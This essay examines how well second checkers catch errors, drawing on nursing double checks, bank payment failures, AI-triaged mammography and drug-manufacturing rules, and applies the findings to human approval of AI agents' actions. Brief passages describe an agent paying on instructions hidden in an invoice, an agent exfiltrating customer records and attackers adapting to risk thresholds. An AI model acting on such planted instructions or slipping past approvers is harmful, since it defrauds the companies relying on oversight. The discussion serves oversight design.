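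The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, disagrees and reads the good-quality studies as favouring double checks in its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. The disagreement is largely about how to interpret a small trial in which 43 pairs of nurses cared for a simulated patient while researchers planted errors. Double-checking nurses caught the wrong dose 33% of the time, against 9% for single-checking nurses, and the wrong drug 100% of the time, against 54%. Those are big differences, but with so few pairs the dose result could be due to chance. The double-checking group also handled insulin while the other group handled a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin. Koyama and colleagues were right to call the evidence insufficient, but this trial does not suggest that double checks fail.

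In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of them. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. Many earlier studies had relied on staff to report their own errors, a weakness this design avoided.

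| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

An auditor counting signatures would have seen good compliance, even though the nurses almost never carried out the rule as written. For these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double checks and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the data are compatible with a 35% reduction or a 21% increase, and with anything in between. This result applies to primed checks, because the 36 independent checks were too few to judge. The group of doses given without a double check was also small and possibly unusual, since nurses may skip a required check when a ward is short-staffed or a patient needs the drug at once.

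The policy left the other 1,577 doses to the nurses' judgement, and they chose to double-check 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower in those doses than in the rest, and the errors were potentially less serious. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a second opinion has a specific doubt, which the colleague then checks. Or perhaps the nurses who ask are more careful to begin with, which an observational study cannot rule out.

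Simulations show in more detail how these checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers recorded 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses checked the faulty step together and missed the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Just under half checked the dose, the item checked most often.

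*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or weakened checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medication rooms, because no second nurse was free, or because the risk seemed low. A double check in the children's hospital took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

Johanna Westbrook, who led the observational study, now wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory checks for high-risk drugs. Researchers found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay over 40 months and 4,417 children. A before-and-after comparison on one unit could miss a small rise in errors, particularly if other safeguards improved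 at the same time.

ISMP takes a milder view, calling the manual double check a relatively weak safeguard that hospitals overuse, but one worth keeping if they apply it selectively and properly. The two positions are fairly close in practice, because under both, hospitals would replace many hurried checks with fewer checks made for a specific reason, although Westbrook leaves the nurse to decide which checks to make.

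### How much a second reviewer can add

If each of two reviewers misses a share m of faults, and their misses are unrelated, both miss m². But real misses tend to coincide, because some faults are hard for everyone and because colleagues share the same training. The correlation r measures this. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. The share that both miss is

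m² + r × m(1 − m).

The second term is the covariance between the two reviewers' misses. If each reviewer scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the average score is m and the variance is m(1 − m). The chance that both miss is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is r times the variance when the reviewers are equally good. Dividing this chance by m gives the second reviewer's miss rate on faults that the first has missed, m + r(1 − m). If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and r is 0.5, the second misses 55% of the faults that get past the first.

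| Caught by one reviewer | Caught by two, r = 0 | Caught by two, r = 0.5 | Caught by two, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 25.4% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.5% | 66.3% |
| 90% | 99% | 94.5% | 90% |

The first row uses the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A second reviewer like them would add about 12 percentage points at best, and about six if r is 0.5. Matching the 89% that Anthropic's classifier blocked would take sixteen such reviewers whose misses were unrelated. If more than 11% of dangerous commands would get past every reviewer, no number of reviewers could match it.

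The second row uses the single-check result from a randomised trial that Westbrook's team published in March 2026. In two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave drugs with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs that had to check independently. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%. Pairs would have caught 88.6% if the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, so the second check added about half the expected improvement. Solving the formula for r gives 0.49, which means the nurses' results were far from independent even though the researchers enforced separate checking.

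The average conceals a large difference between groups.

| Nurses | Checking alone | Independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| Five years' experience or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 67.0% |

For the experienced nurses, r is about 0.17, and the second check was clearly worthwhile if the hospital could spare an extra five minutes for each set of drugs. The formula doesn't work for the newer nurses. It assumes that people check as well in pairs as they do alone, so it cannot produce a pair that does worse than one person. The fall from 73% to 67% could be due to chance, but these nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair.

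Westbrook emphasises that nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. That figure appears to describe individual nurses, since pairs caught more errors than single nurses did. It supports her argument that people try less hard in pairs, but a hospital deciding whether to keep independent checks should look at the pairs' combined result.

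### Whether people relax when somebody else also checks

Psychologists call this reduced effort social loafing. For example, people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too. Researchers usually find more of it when nobody can tell who contributed what, and when a partner already does the job well.

Loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. In the experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants supervised an automated system, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. Partners who expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks, and each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, they found no more than one person did. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and the pairs found more failures.

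Those pairs monitored the system at the same time, but approvals usually come in sequence. Dietlind Cymek and her colleague Dietrich Manzey tested that arrangement in 2022 with a simulated chemical plant. Participants handled three tasks at once, one of which was quality control, and some of them shared that task with a partner who checked before or after them. In one version, the second checker could not see the first one's verdicts, and neither checker reduced their effort. In the other, second checkers saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, did much less checking and found fewer defects. They did not put the saved effort into the task they alone were responsible for. First checkers again did not reduce their effort. In both versions, pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

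Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, then removed the competing tasks. About 60 people in each of two experiments searched 320 blurry images, made to resemble mammograms, for a letter E among similar-looking Fs, which only a tenth of the images contained. In the first experiment, second inspectors saw nothing of the first inspection. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. The members of those pairs individually found 50% and 46%. If their misses had been completely unrelated, the pairs would have found about 73%, so keeping the two inspections apart produced almost all the benefit that the simple formula predicts.

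In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks on the images, supposedly from their partner. The marks were correct for the first 240 images and then stopped, as if a good colleague had become tired. On the last 80 images, second inspectors found 34% of the targets, about the same as the 36% found by people working alone. Over the whole session, they spent less time per image than first inspectors, 7.0 seconds against 8.9. Pairs together again performed better than single inspectors. Cymek suggests that loafing was weaker here because participants had nothing else to do. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

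An employee who approves an agent's actions between other jobs is in the worse of the two positions, because other work is waiting and the agent is usually right. A machine partner can also make people less attentive. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people looked for defects on circuit boards that a fairly reliable robot had already inspected. They examined the boards about as thoroughly as people working alone did, but found fewer of the defects that the robot had missed. A log of which documents an approver opened would not detect that kind of inattention.

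Evidence from other industries is mixed. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology, and none showed that two people detect errors better than one. Cymek's experiments were more encouraging, and the type of check probably accounts for some of the difference. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains, and those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together.

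### Nearly $900 million to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay a loan that was not due until 2023. Seward & Kissel's *Down to the Wire* (2022) explains that Citibank, as the loan's administrative agent, was responsible for collecting payments from Revlon and passing them on to the lenders.

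Judge Jesse Furman's trial judgment of February 2021 describes the error. To pay the interest in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, then had to divert the principal into a "wash account", an internal account that would keep the money inside the bank. The bank's manual told staff to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal", but a contractor in India filled in only "principal".

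Citibank called its procedure a six-eye check because three people had to approve the payment. A second contractor reviewed the entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval, writing that the principal was going to the wash account. All three wrongly believed that filling in the one field was enough. Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue. Furman noted that the warning gave no amount. Because the interest was supposed to leave the bank, staff would have seen the same warning if they had entered the payment correctly.

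Nothing in the judgment suggests that the three were inattentive. They examined the screen and saw what they expected. For this fault the correlation between their misses was 1, and a fourth approver with the same understanding of the fields would have approved the payment too. If someone who had not seen the entry had been asked how much money should leave the bank that day, they would have said $7.8 million. Comparing that figure with the total on the outgoing transfers would have exposed the error.

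Citibank already had a record of what it intended to pay, because it sent the lenders notices that mentioned only interest. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2021), Furman contrasted the rigorous check on transfers with the lack of rigorous controls on these notices, and recommended that banks standardise them. A clear notice makes it harder for a recipient to claim that a mistaken payment looked intentional. The checker could also use the notice as an independent source, if the bank prepares it separately from the payment.

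Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could, because he thought they had reasonably believed that a bank like Citibank would not make such a mistake. An appeals court vacated the judgment in September 2022, and Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* records that Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders by mid-December. By then, the bank had spent more than two years trying to recover a payment that three people had approved.

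### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee missed the error, and so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next day, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), citing the Financial Times. The Financial Times traced the figure to a rarely used backup screen whose amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee should have deleted.

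A third employee caught the error 90 minutes after the bank posted it, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. According to Fortune (2025), that employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The first two employees had looked at the payment itself. An $81 trillion error is much harder to overlook in the balances, so the third employee need not have been a better checker than the first two.

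No money left the bank, and Citigroup told Lake (2025) that there had been no impact on the bank or its client. But the check before posting failed to catch an amount more than thirty times the bank's total assets. A software limit on the size of a credit would have stopped it automatically. *Bank error in your favor* (Lang, 2025) reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024. Nobody can calculate the checkers' catch rate from these cases without knowing how many errors the checkers stopped.

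Timing separated this incident from the Revlon payment. Citibank noticed the Revlon mistake the next day, when the lenders already had the money.

### What a weak checker still does against fraud

These studies and incidents all concern honest mistakes. A second person can be poor at finding errors and still deter theft. Someone who misreads a prescription does not know it, so expecting a colleague to check does not prevent that mistake. A thief knows which payment is false and has to weigh the chance that the other person will look. Being caught stealing also has far worse consequences than having an error corrected.

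A checker who misses most false payments can still be likely to catch a thief who submits many. If a checker notices 13.6% of false payments, a single one gets through 86% of the time. A thief who tries ten has about a 77% chance of being caught at least once, if each attempt carries the same risk. The thief could lower that risk by learning the checker's habits and, for instance, submitting false payments just before the weekend. That is one reason to rotate checkers and not to let employees choose who approves their work.

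Some two-person rules require the second person to examine very little. Many hospitals require a witness when a nurse discards leftover opioids, and the witness only has to see the drug being discarded. Westbrook's case against mandatory double checks is based on errors and nursing time, so it doesn't justify dropping these witnesses. Similarly, a bank that found its second approver useless at spotting wrong account numbers would still have a reason to stop one employee from releasing money alone.

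Deterrence works less well when an AI agent prepares the payments. The threat of dismissal does not deter an agent following instructions an outsider hid in an invoice, and the outsider may lose nothing when an approver refuses a payment. With a 13.6% catch rate, about six false payments would go through, on average, before the first refusal. The company would limit its losses only if it responded to that refusal by stopping the agent and examining the payments already sent.

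## Double reading of mammograms: a two-person rule cut back by risk

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The second reading serves only to catch cancers that the first reader misses. It does not have to deter theft, as a second approver at a bank does, because nobody gains by overlooking a tumour. A programme therefore loses little by dropping the second reading where it catches almost nothing. Swedish researchers tested this on more than 100,000 women by letting AI software decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

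### Two readers and a way to settle disagreements

Radiologists in screening programmes like Germany's interpret hundreds of mammograms a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

The two readers usually work independently. If they disagree, they can discuss the case until they reach a consensus, or a third reader can decide (arbitration). A programme could instead recall every woman whom either reader flagged for further tests, but it would recall more healthy women.

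The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) put the share of cancers caught at 75% for one reader and 83% for two, based on three studies. If the readers' misses were unrelated, two would catch about 94%. The formula from the nursing studies gives a correlation of about 0.57 between their misses. Some of the gap between 83% and 94% may arise after the reading, because arbitration can overrule the one reader who spotted the cancer.

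Per 100,000 mammograms, double reading found 37 more cancers than single reading. It also produced 443 more false alarms, although this could be due to chance. Ten members of the expert panel judged the benefit "small", nine judged it "moderate" and one abstained. The panel noted that double reading helps more when readers are less experienced, the reverse of the pattern among the nurses in Westbrook's trial.

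### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups, 19 of whom were later excluded from the analysis. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, software called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial.

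The AI-supported group needed 44.2% less reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review. Using one reader instead of two halves the readings for an examination, so about 88% of the examinations must have had a single reader. For every 100,000 women, radiologists would do about 112,000 readings instead of 200,000.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the detection rates from the systematic review. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a screening did not find them.

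| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers, and the true increase is probably between 9% and 51%. False alarms did not increase significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that their rate was 1.5% in both groups in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

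The gain must come from the software's marks and scores, or from radiologists reading more closely when they knew a case was risky, since removing a reader cannot by itself find more cancers. Sorting examinations by risk may have helped them do so, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a separate study, the older version of Transpara that MASAI used gave the top score to 87% of screen-detected cancers. If the same held in MASAI, about one in 20 of the top-scoring examinations contained a cancer that screening found, compared with one in 160 overall.

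MASAI therefore tested risk tiers and detection support together. It doesn't show what would happen if a programme used the scores to drop second readings but gave the remaining radiologist no detection support.

### Interval cancers and the non-inferiority margin

The number of interval cancers gives a better indication of how many cancers screening misses than the number it finds. In MASAI, interval cancers were those diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Readers missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew quickly afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, and Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, told Live Science, for *A second set of eyes*, that their rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality".

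MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, in this case 20%. Standard reading had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the AI-supported method could have had a true rate of up to about 2.11 and still have counted as non-inferior. That would mean one extra interval cancer for roughly every 2,800 women. Whether 44% less reading would justify that increase is a value judgement that the trial cannot settle.

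The measured rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed because the upper end was below 20%. The difference was about 82 interval cancers against 93, which could easily be chance. Press coverage often presented the 12% as an achievement, and Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, called it clinically relevant in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The trial gives good evidence that the AI-supported method is not much worse, but weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

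### Why the researchers could run this test

Most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms or appear at a later screening, and doctors then diagnose them whether or not anyone is running a study. The researchers could count these later diagnoses, which did not depend on the original readers' opinion. The task also changed little, since radiologists answered one question about one kind of image throughout.

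A fixed score determined when the second reader was dropped, so staff could not choose where to send difficult cases. The comparison group was essential because some interval cancers occur however well radiologists read. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76 among similar women whose mammograms were read by two radiologists over the same months. The research on severity tiers for drug alerts lacked such a group because it compared different hospitals or different years.

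### Readers who lean on the score

A radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS, Britain's health service, judged the same 60 mammograms twice, six weeks apart, the second time with AI. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less. But for healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, they gave the right answer more often with AI than without, though still only 39% of the time.

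In MASAI's design, when the software underrates a cancer, the woman loses her second reader and the low score gives the remaining reader a reason to relax, so the two safeguards can fail on the same case.

However, Taib and colleagues deliberately filled their test set with software errors, and the AI had missed 14 of its 40 cancers. MASAI's radiologists also saw the scores, in ordinary screening, so its results already include any harm from relying on them. That makes MASAI better evidence of the net effect on a screening programme than a laboratory study with ten readers. Radiologists could still trust the software more after five years than they did in the trial.

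Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided the problem by hiding the AI result from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how a high enough score from the software sent a case to the consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Hiding the result keeps the radiologists' readings independent of the software, but this setup saves no work while two radiologists still read every mammogram.

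### Tumours that might never have caused harm

Screening can find slow-growing tumours that would never have troubled the woman, and she may then have surgery for nothing. This is called overdiagnosis, and sensitivity is a poor guard against it, because it equals

cancers found ÷ (cancers found + interval cancers).

Harmless tumours raise the detection rate just as dangerous ones do. In MASAI, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers were therefore ones that a later screening round would have found anyway or that did not need to be found.

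The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* replies that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue and are a common source of overdiagnosis. This evidence is partly convincing, although some small invasive tumours also grow slowly. The next screening round could help settle the matter, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI-supported group if the software mainly brought diagnoses forward.

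### Other software and other populations

Miranda Gómez points out that MASAI took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity.

Even a new version of the same software can change what a score means. In the comparison of Transpara versions, the newer one gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave a 10 to about 45% of interval cancers. A programme that kept the rule "two readers for a 10" after an update would be using a somewhat different rule from the one MASAI tested.

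Studies of other systems have found broadly similar results. In a study of 115,973 NHS scans, Google's software found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, according to Imperial College London. But when the software replaced one of the two readers, a third expert had to settle disagreements more often, as Digital Health reports in *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*. This extra arbitration offsets some of the work saved.

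The systematic review pooled MASAI with two other prospective studies, one of them ScreenTrustCAD, and found a 13% higher detection rate, with a range from 17% lower to 55% higher. The review advises against using that number because the studies asked different questions. Broad evidence supports using AI to help read mammograms, but only MASAI provides randomised evidence for this way of assigning one reader or two.

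### What screening authorities have decided

In July 2026 the European Commission's guidelines still suggested two readers. They advised against replacing double reading with a single reader supported by AI, and suggested giving AI support to both readers instead. The Commission's panel rated the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low. MASAI doesn't exactly match either option, since most of its examinations had one reader and the riskiest had two.

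Italian specialists went further in new, non-binding guidelines, which suggest using AI to choose which mammograms need two readers but not to replace the second reader, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*. The coordinator of Italy's national screening observatory also wants health professionals to measure the software's accuracy locally, which is a sensible response to doubts about its accuracy in other populations.

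England began a larger trial, EDITH, on 23 November 2026. It will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, describes a trial at about 30 screening centres, randomised by clinic day. Researchers will compare reading by two humans against using AI as the second reader and against using AI to sort the mammograms beforehand. They also plan a method for monitoring the software after a national rollout. Ireland's health service was still "exploring" the technology in October, as The Irish Times reported in *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).

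### Which of these conditions agent actions meet

A company could easily create a comparison group for an AI agent's actions by having its software randomly send half of the low-risk payments to one approver and half to two. It could also fix a risk score in advance. It would be harder to find out which actions were faulty. A payment to the wrong account usually comes to light because the supplier who was owed the money complains. A payment on a convincing forged invoice may go unnoticed if the company never owed anyone the money. If an agent copies customer records to an outside server, the company may never find out. If the company counted only reported faults, the kinds that are hardest to notice would look safest.

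The task also changes too quickly to be studied in a trial like MASAI, whose main result was published more than four years after the first women joined. Over a few months of 2026, Anthropic changed both the rules and the model behind Claude Code's classifier, and users can give an agent a new tool or a new kind of job at any time. Unlike tumours, attackers can also adapt to the threshold.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so even a successful result would support only going from two readers to one. Most schemes for agents, however, would let the lowest tier of actions run without human review. The closest equivalent in breast screening is a Norwegian proposal for AI to read scans first and radiologists to see only the high-risk ones, which Yao and Chae (2026) discuss in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. The Norwegian researchers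 estimated from past examinations that this could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. No randomised trial has yet confirmed that estimate.

The number of payments also matters, because it affects how long it takes to collect enough cases. MASAI's wide range for interval cancers rested on about 175 cases. Suppose the payments agent described earlier releases 80 payments a day on 250 days a year, and one in 1,000 is faulty and gets past the checkers. The company would record 20 such cases a year and need almost nine years to reach 175. A payment processor with a million similar payments a year would reach 175 in about nine weeks, plus however long its customers take to report the errors.

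## Drug manufacturing and share trading: rules that accept a machine check

In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Regulators of drug factories and stock markets have gone further in letting software replace people. Where American drug manufacturing rules call for two people, one is enough if automated equipment performs the step. On stock exchanges, software sends orders without human approval, within limits that other software enforces. A company applying a two-person rule to an AI agent could borrow either arrangement if the agent can meet the conditions.

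### One person to do the work, another to check it

American drug factories follow the current good manufacturing practice (GMP) regulations in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part 211 (21 CFR 211). For certain steps, the rules require a second person to check the first person's work, such as by confirming the weight of an active ingredient. In *The 2008 Update of US GMP* (LCGC Europe, 2008), consultant Bob McDowall calls this "four eyes" approach a cornerstone of any quality system. The check protects patients and stops a company from spending money on a batch that will fail.

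The regulations date from 1978, before factories had computerised much of this work. Companies kept asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) whether they still needed two people when a computer did the weighing. McDowall points out that the FDA had already answered in its 1978 commentary on the rules that the computer replaces the person who does the work, and one human confirms that the computer is working as intended. Many companies had adopted a stricter reading and never revisited it.

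### The FDA policy of 1982

The FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing* (1987), a policy that the agency first issued in 1982, deals with a related problem. A factory keeps a record of how it made each batch, and the record must identify the persons who performed, supervised or checked each significant step. Companies wanted to know what to write when the "person" was a computer. The FDA reasoned that the record exists to show that each step was done properly, and that a computer might provide the same assurance or more. A company might then not need to record a check on every step, provided that it

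- documents that the program contains adequate checks, and how the program itself performs;
- validates the program, which means showing by tests that it does its job reliably;
- records specific checks of the initial step, any branching steps (where the process can go more than one way) and the final step.

If a process has 200 steps and six of them are branching steps in the middle, the company records eight checks instead of 200.

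A note to the policy adds a standard for computers that check a step. The company has to show that the computer examines the same conditions a human would look for and is at least as accurate as a human. The nurses in Westbrook's trial caught 66.3% of planted errors when they checked alone, so software that replaced such a checker would only have to match that rate. But it would also have to examine everything the person did. A scale, for example, can confirm that a scoop of powder weighs 500 grams but can't detect that the powder is the wrong colour.

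### What the FDA accepted in 2008, and what it refused

In December 2007 the FDA tried to write its position into the regulations by a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial changes. It received significant objections, withdrew that version, and published *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* in September 2008, with replies to the comments. Under the new paragraph, 21 CFR 211.68(c), automated equipment can satisfy a requirement for one person to perform an operation and another to check it if "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation". The paragraph was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*.

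The company must also calibrate, inspect or check the equipment routinely under a written programme, and check the computer's inputs and outputs for accuracy. How often it checks these depends on how complex and reliable the system is.

The paragraph covers weighing and measuring ingredients, adding them to a batch, calculating the yield (how much product came out compared with how much should have), cleaning and maintaining equipment, and the significant steps in the batch record. It does not cover laboratory tests. The FDA explained that a person typically starts a laboratory test and makes sure the equipment works, so a second person still has to review the results. LCGC Europe gives a more convincing reason: a chemist often has to interpret the data from a laboratory instrument, whereas a temperature reading from a steriliser usually needs no interpretation and nobody can alter it.

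Some companies wanted the FDA to go further, arguing that a validated system with real-time alarms needs no human check. The FDA replied that computers malfunction, which could put a defective drug on the market, and that no automated system can completely replace human oversight. Another company argued that validation is itself an independent check, and more reliable than a person watching. The FDA disagreed, because confirming that equipment has passed its tests is different from checking what it actually did.

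Companies also asked to have a machine check a person's work. In one example, a worker adds an ingredient by hand and a system scans the bar codes to confirm it is the right one. The FDA refused to let the scanner replace the second person.

| Who performs the step | Who checks it | Accepted for the covered steps |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Another person | Yes |
| Equipment | A person | Yes |
| A person | Equipment | No |
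| Equipment | Equipment | No |

The reasons for the third row are weak. The FDA answered the bar-code example by repeating that people must verify steps that machines perform, but in the example a person performed the step. A scanner compares two codes more reliably than a tired colleague reading labels at the end of a shift. One commenter pointed out that the 1982 policy covers steps "checked by a computerized system". The FDA replied that the policy only explains how to identify people in batch records. That is hard to reconcile with the policy's note, which has no purpose unless a computer may check a step.

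The agency was more flexible about what the human check involves. Its draft required one person to verify that the equipment performed the operations "accurately", and companies feared that staff would have to repeat every calculation by hand. The FDA changed the wording to rule that out. In a process that adds ingredients continuously, nobody has to witness each addition, as long as the company has a suitable system of oversight. For automated cleaning, the checker can start from the machine's own report but may need more, such as testing the rinse water, measuring how much cleaning fluid the machine used, or confirming that the alarm works.

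The person confirms that a machine with a known job has done that job, partly from evidence the machine did not produce. This kind of check is far from per-action approval.

### An AI agent in a drug factory

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter sent on 2 April 2026 to a small manufacturer of homeopathic products in Michigan. The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. It had also sold drugs without validating how it made them. When inspectors pointed out the missing validation, the company replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it.

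If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for GMP work. The inspectors also found insects and filth, and the company had not tested its products for microbes, so AI was not the factory's main problem. Still, the letter shows where the FDA expects human review. A person who approves a production procedure makes one decision that affects every batch and can spend a day on it.

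### Europe's Annex 11 and the draft Annex 22

European regulators accept the machine checker that the FDA refused, at least for manual data entry. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the part of the EU's GMP guidelines that covers computers, requires an additional check of critical data entered by hand, either "by a second operator or by validated electronic means". A computer that replaces a manual operation must not increase the overall risk of the process. However, the system may allow only a Qualified Person, the individual legally responsible for the release of a finished batch, to certify it.

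In 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, consulted on a revision of *Annex 11*. The draft's section on data no longer mentions a second operator. Under the draft, systems should, where applicable, check whether a typed value is plausible and alert the user if it is not. This could catch a dose entered as 5,000 milligrams instead of 50, but not one entered as 55.

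The draft also warns that reviewing every entry in an audit trail, the automatic log of who changed what, "may not be effective". Reviewers should instead choose entries based on risk. They should not have been involved in the work, and should normally finish the review before the batch is released.

The consultation included a new annex on AI, PIC/S's *Annex 22*. It would apply to models used where a mistake could directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity. Such a model must be static (it does not learn during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The annex permits them in other work if qualified staff take responsibility for ensuring that the output is suitable.

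For the models it allows, the draft sets conditions much like the FDA's 1982 ones. A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company must know how well that process performs. There must be enough test data for statistical confidence, and the people who train the model must not have seen it. If a small company cannot keep those roles apart, the draft applies a two-person rule, under which someone who has seen the test data may work on the model only in a pair with a colleague who has not.

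A company may test a model less thoroughly if a human makes the final decision. It then has to define that person's responsibilities and monitor their "training and consistent performance" as it would in any other manual process. Depending on the risk, the person may have to review every output. This standard is stricter than the one most companies apply to human review of AI agents, because the company has to measure the reviewer's performance, which it could do with a seeded test.

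Even a conscientious reviewer can miss errors that appear only across many items. The consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client's AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing incidents, and the quality team approved each rating. Months later, a periodic review compared sites and found that one site's incidents had always been rated medium or low. The model had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the model did not find words such as "sterile", it gave a low score. Each rating had looked plausible to the person who approved it, and a second approver would probably have agreed.

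The ban on generative models may not last. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that many commenters on the draft wanted rules based on risk, not on the type of technology. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop in June and July on whether guardrails could make such models acceptable, according to its *Good manufacturing practice*. It asked experts how guardrails can remain effective when the underlying model changes, and whether some critical decisions are ones for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

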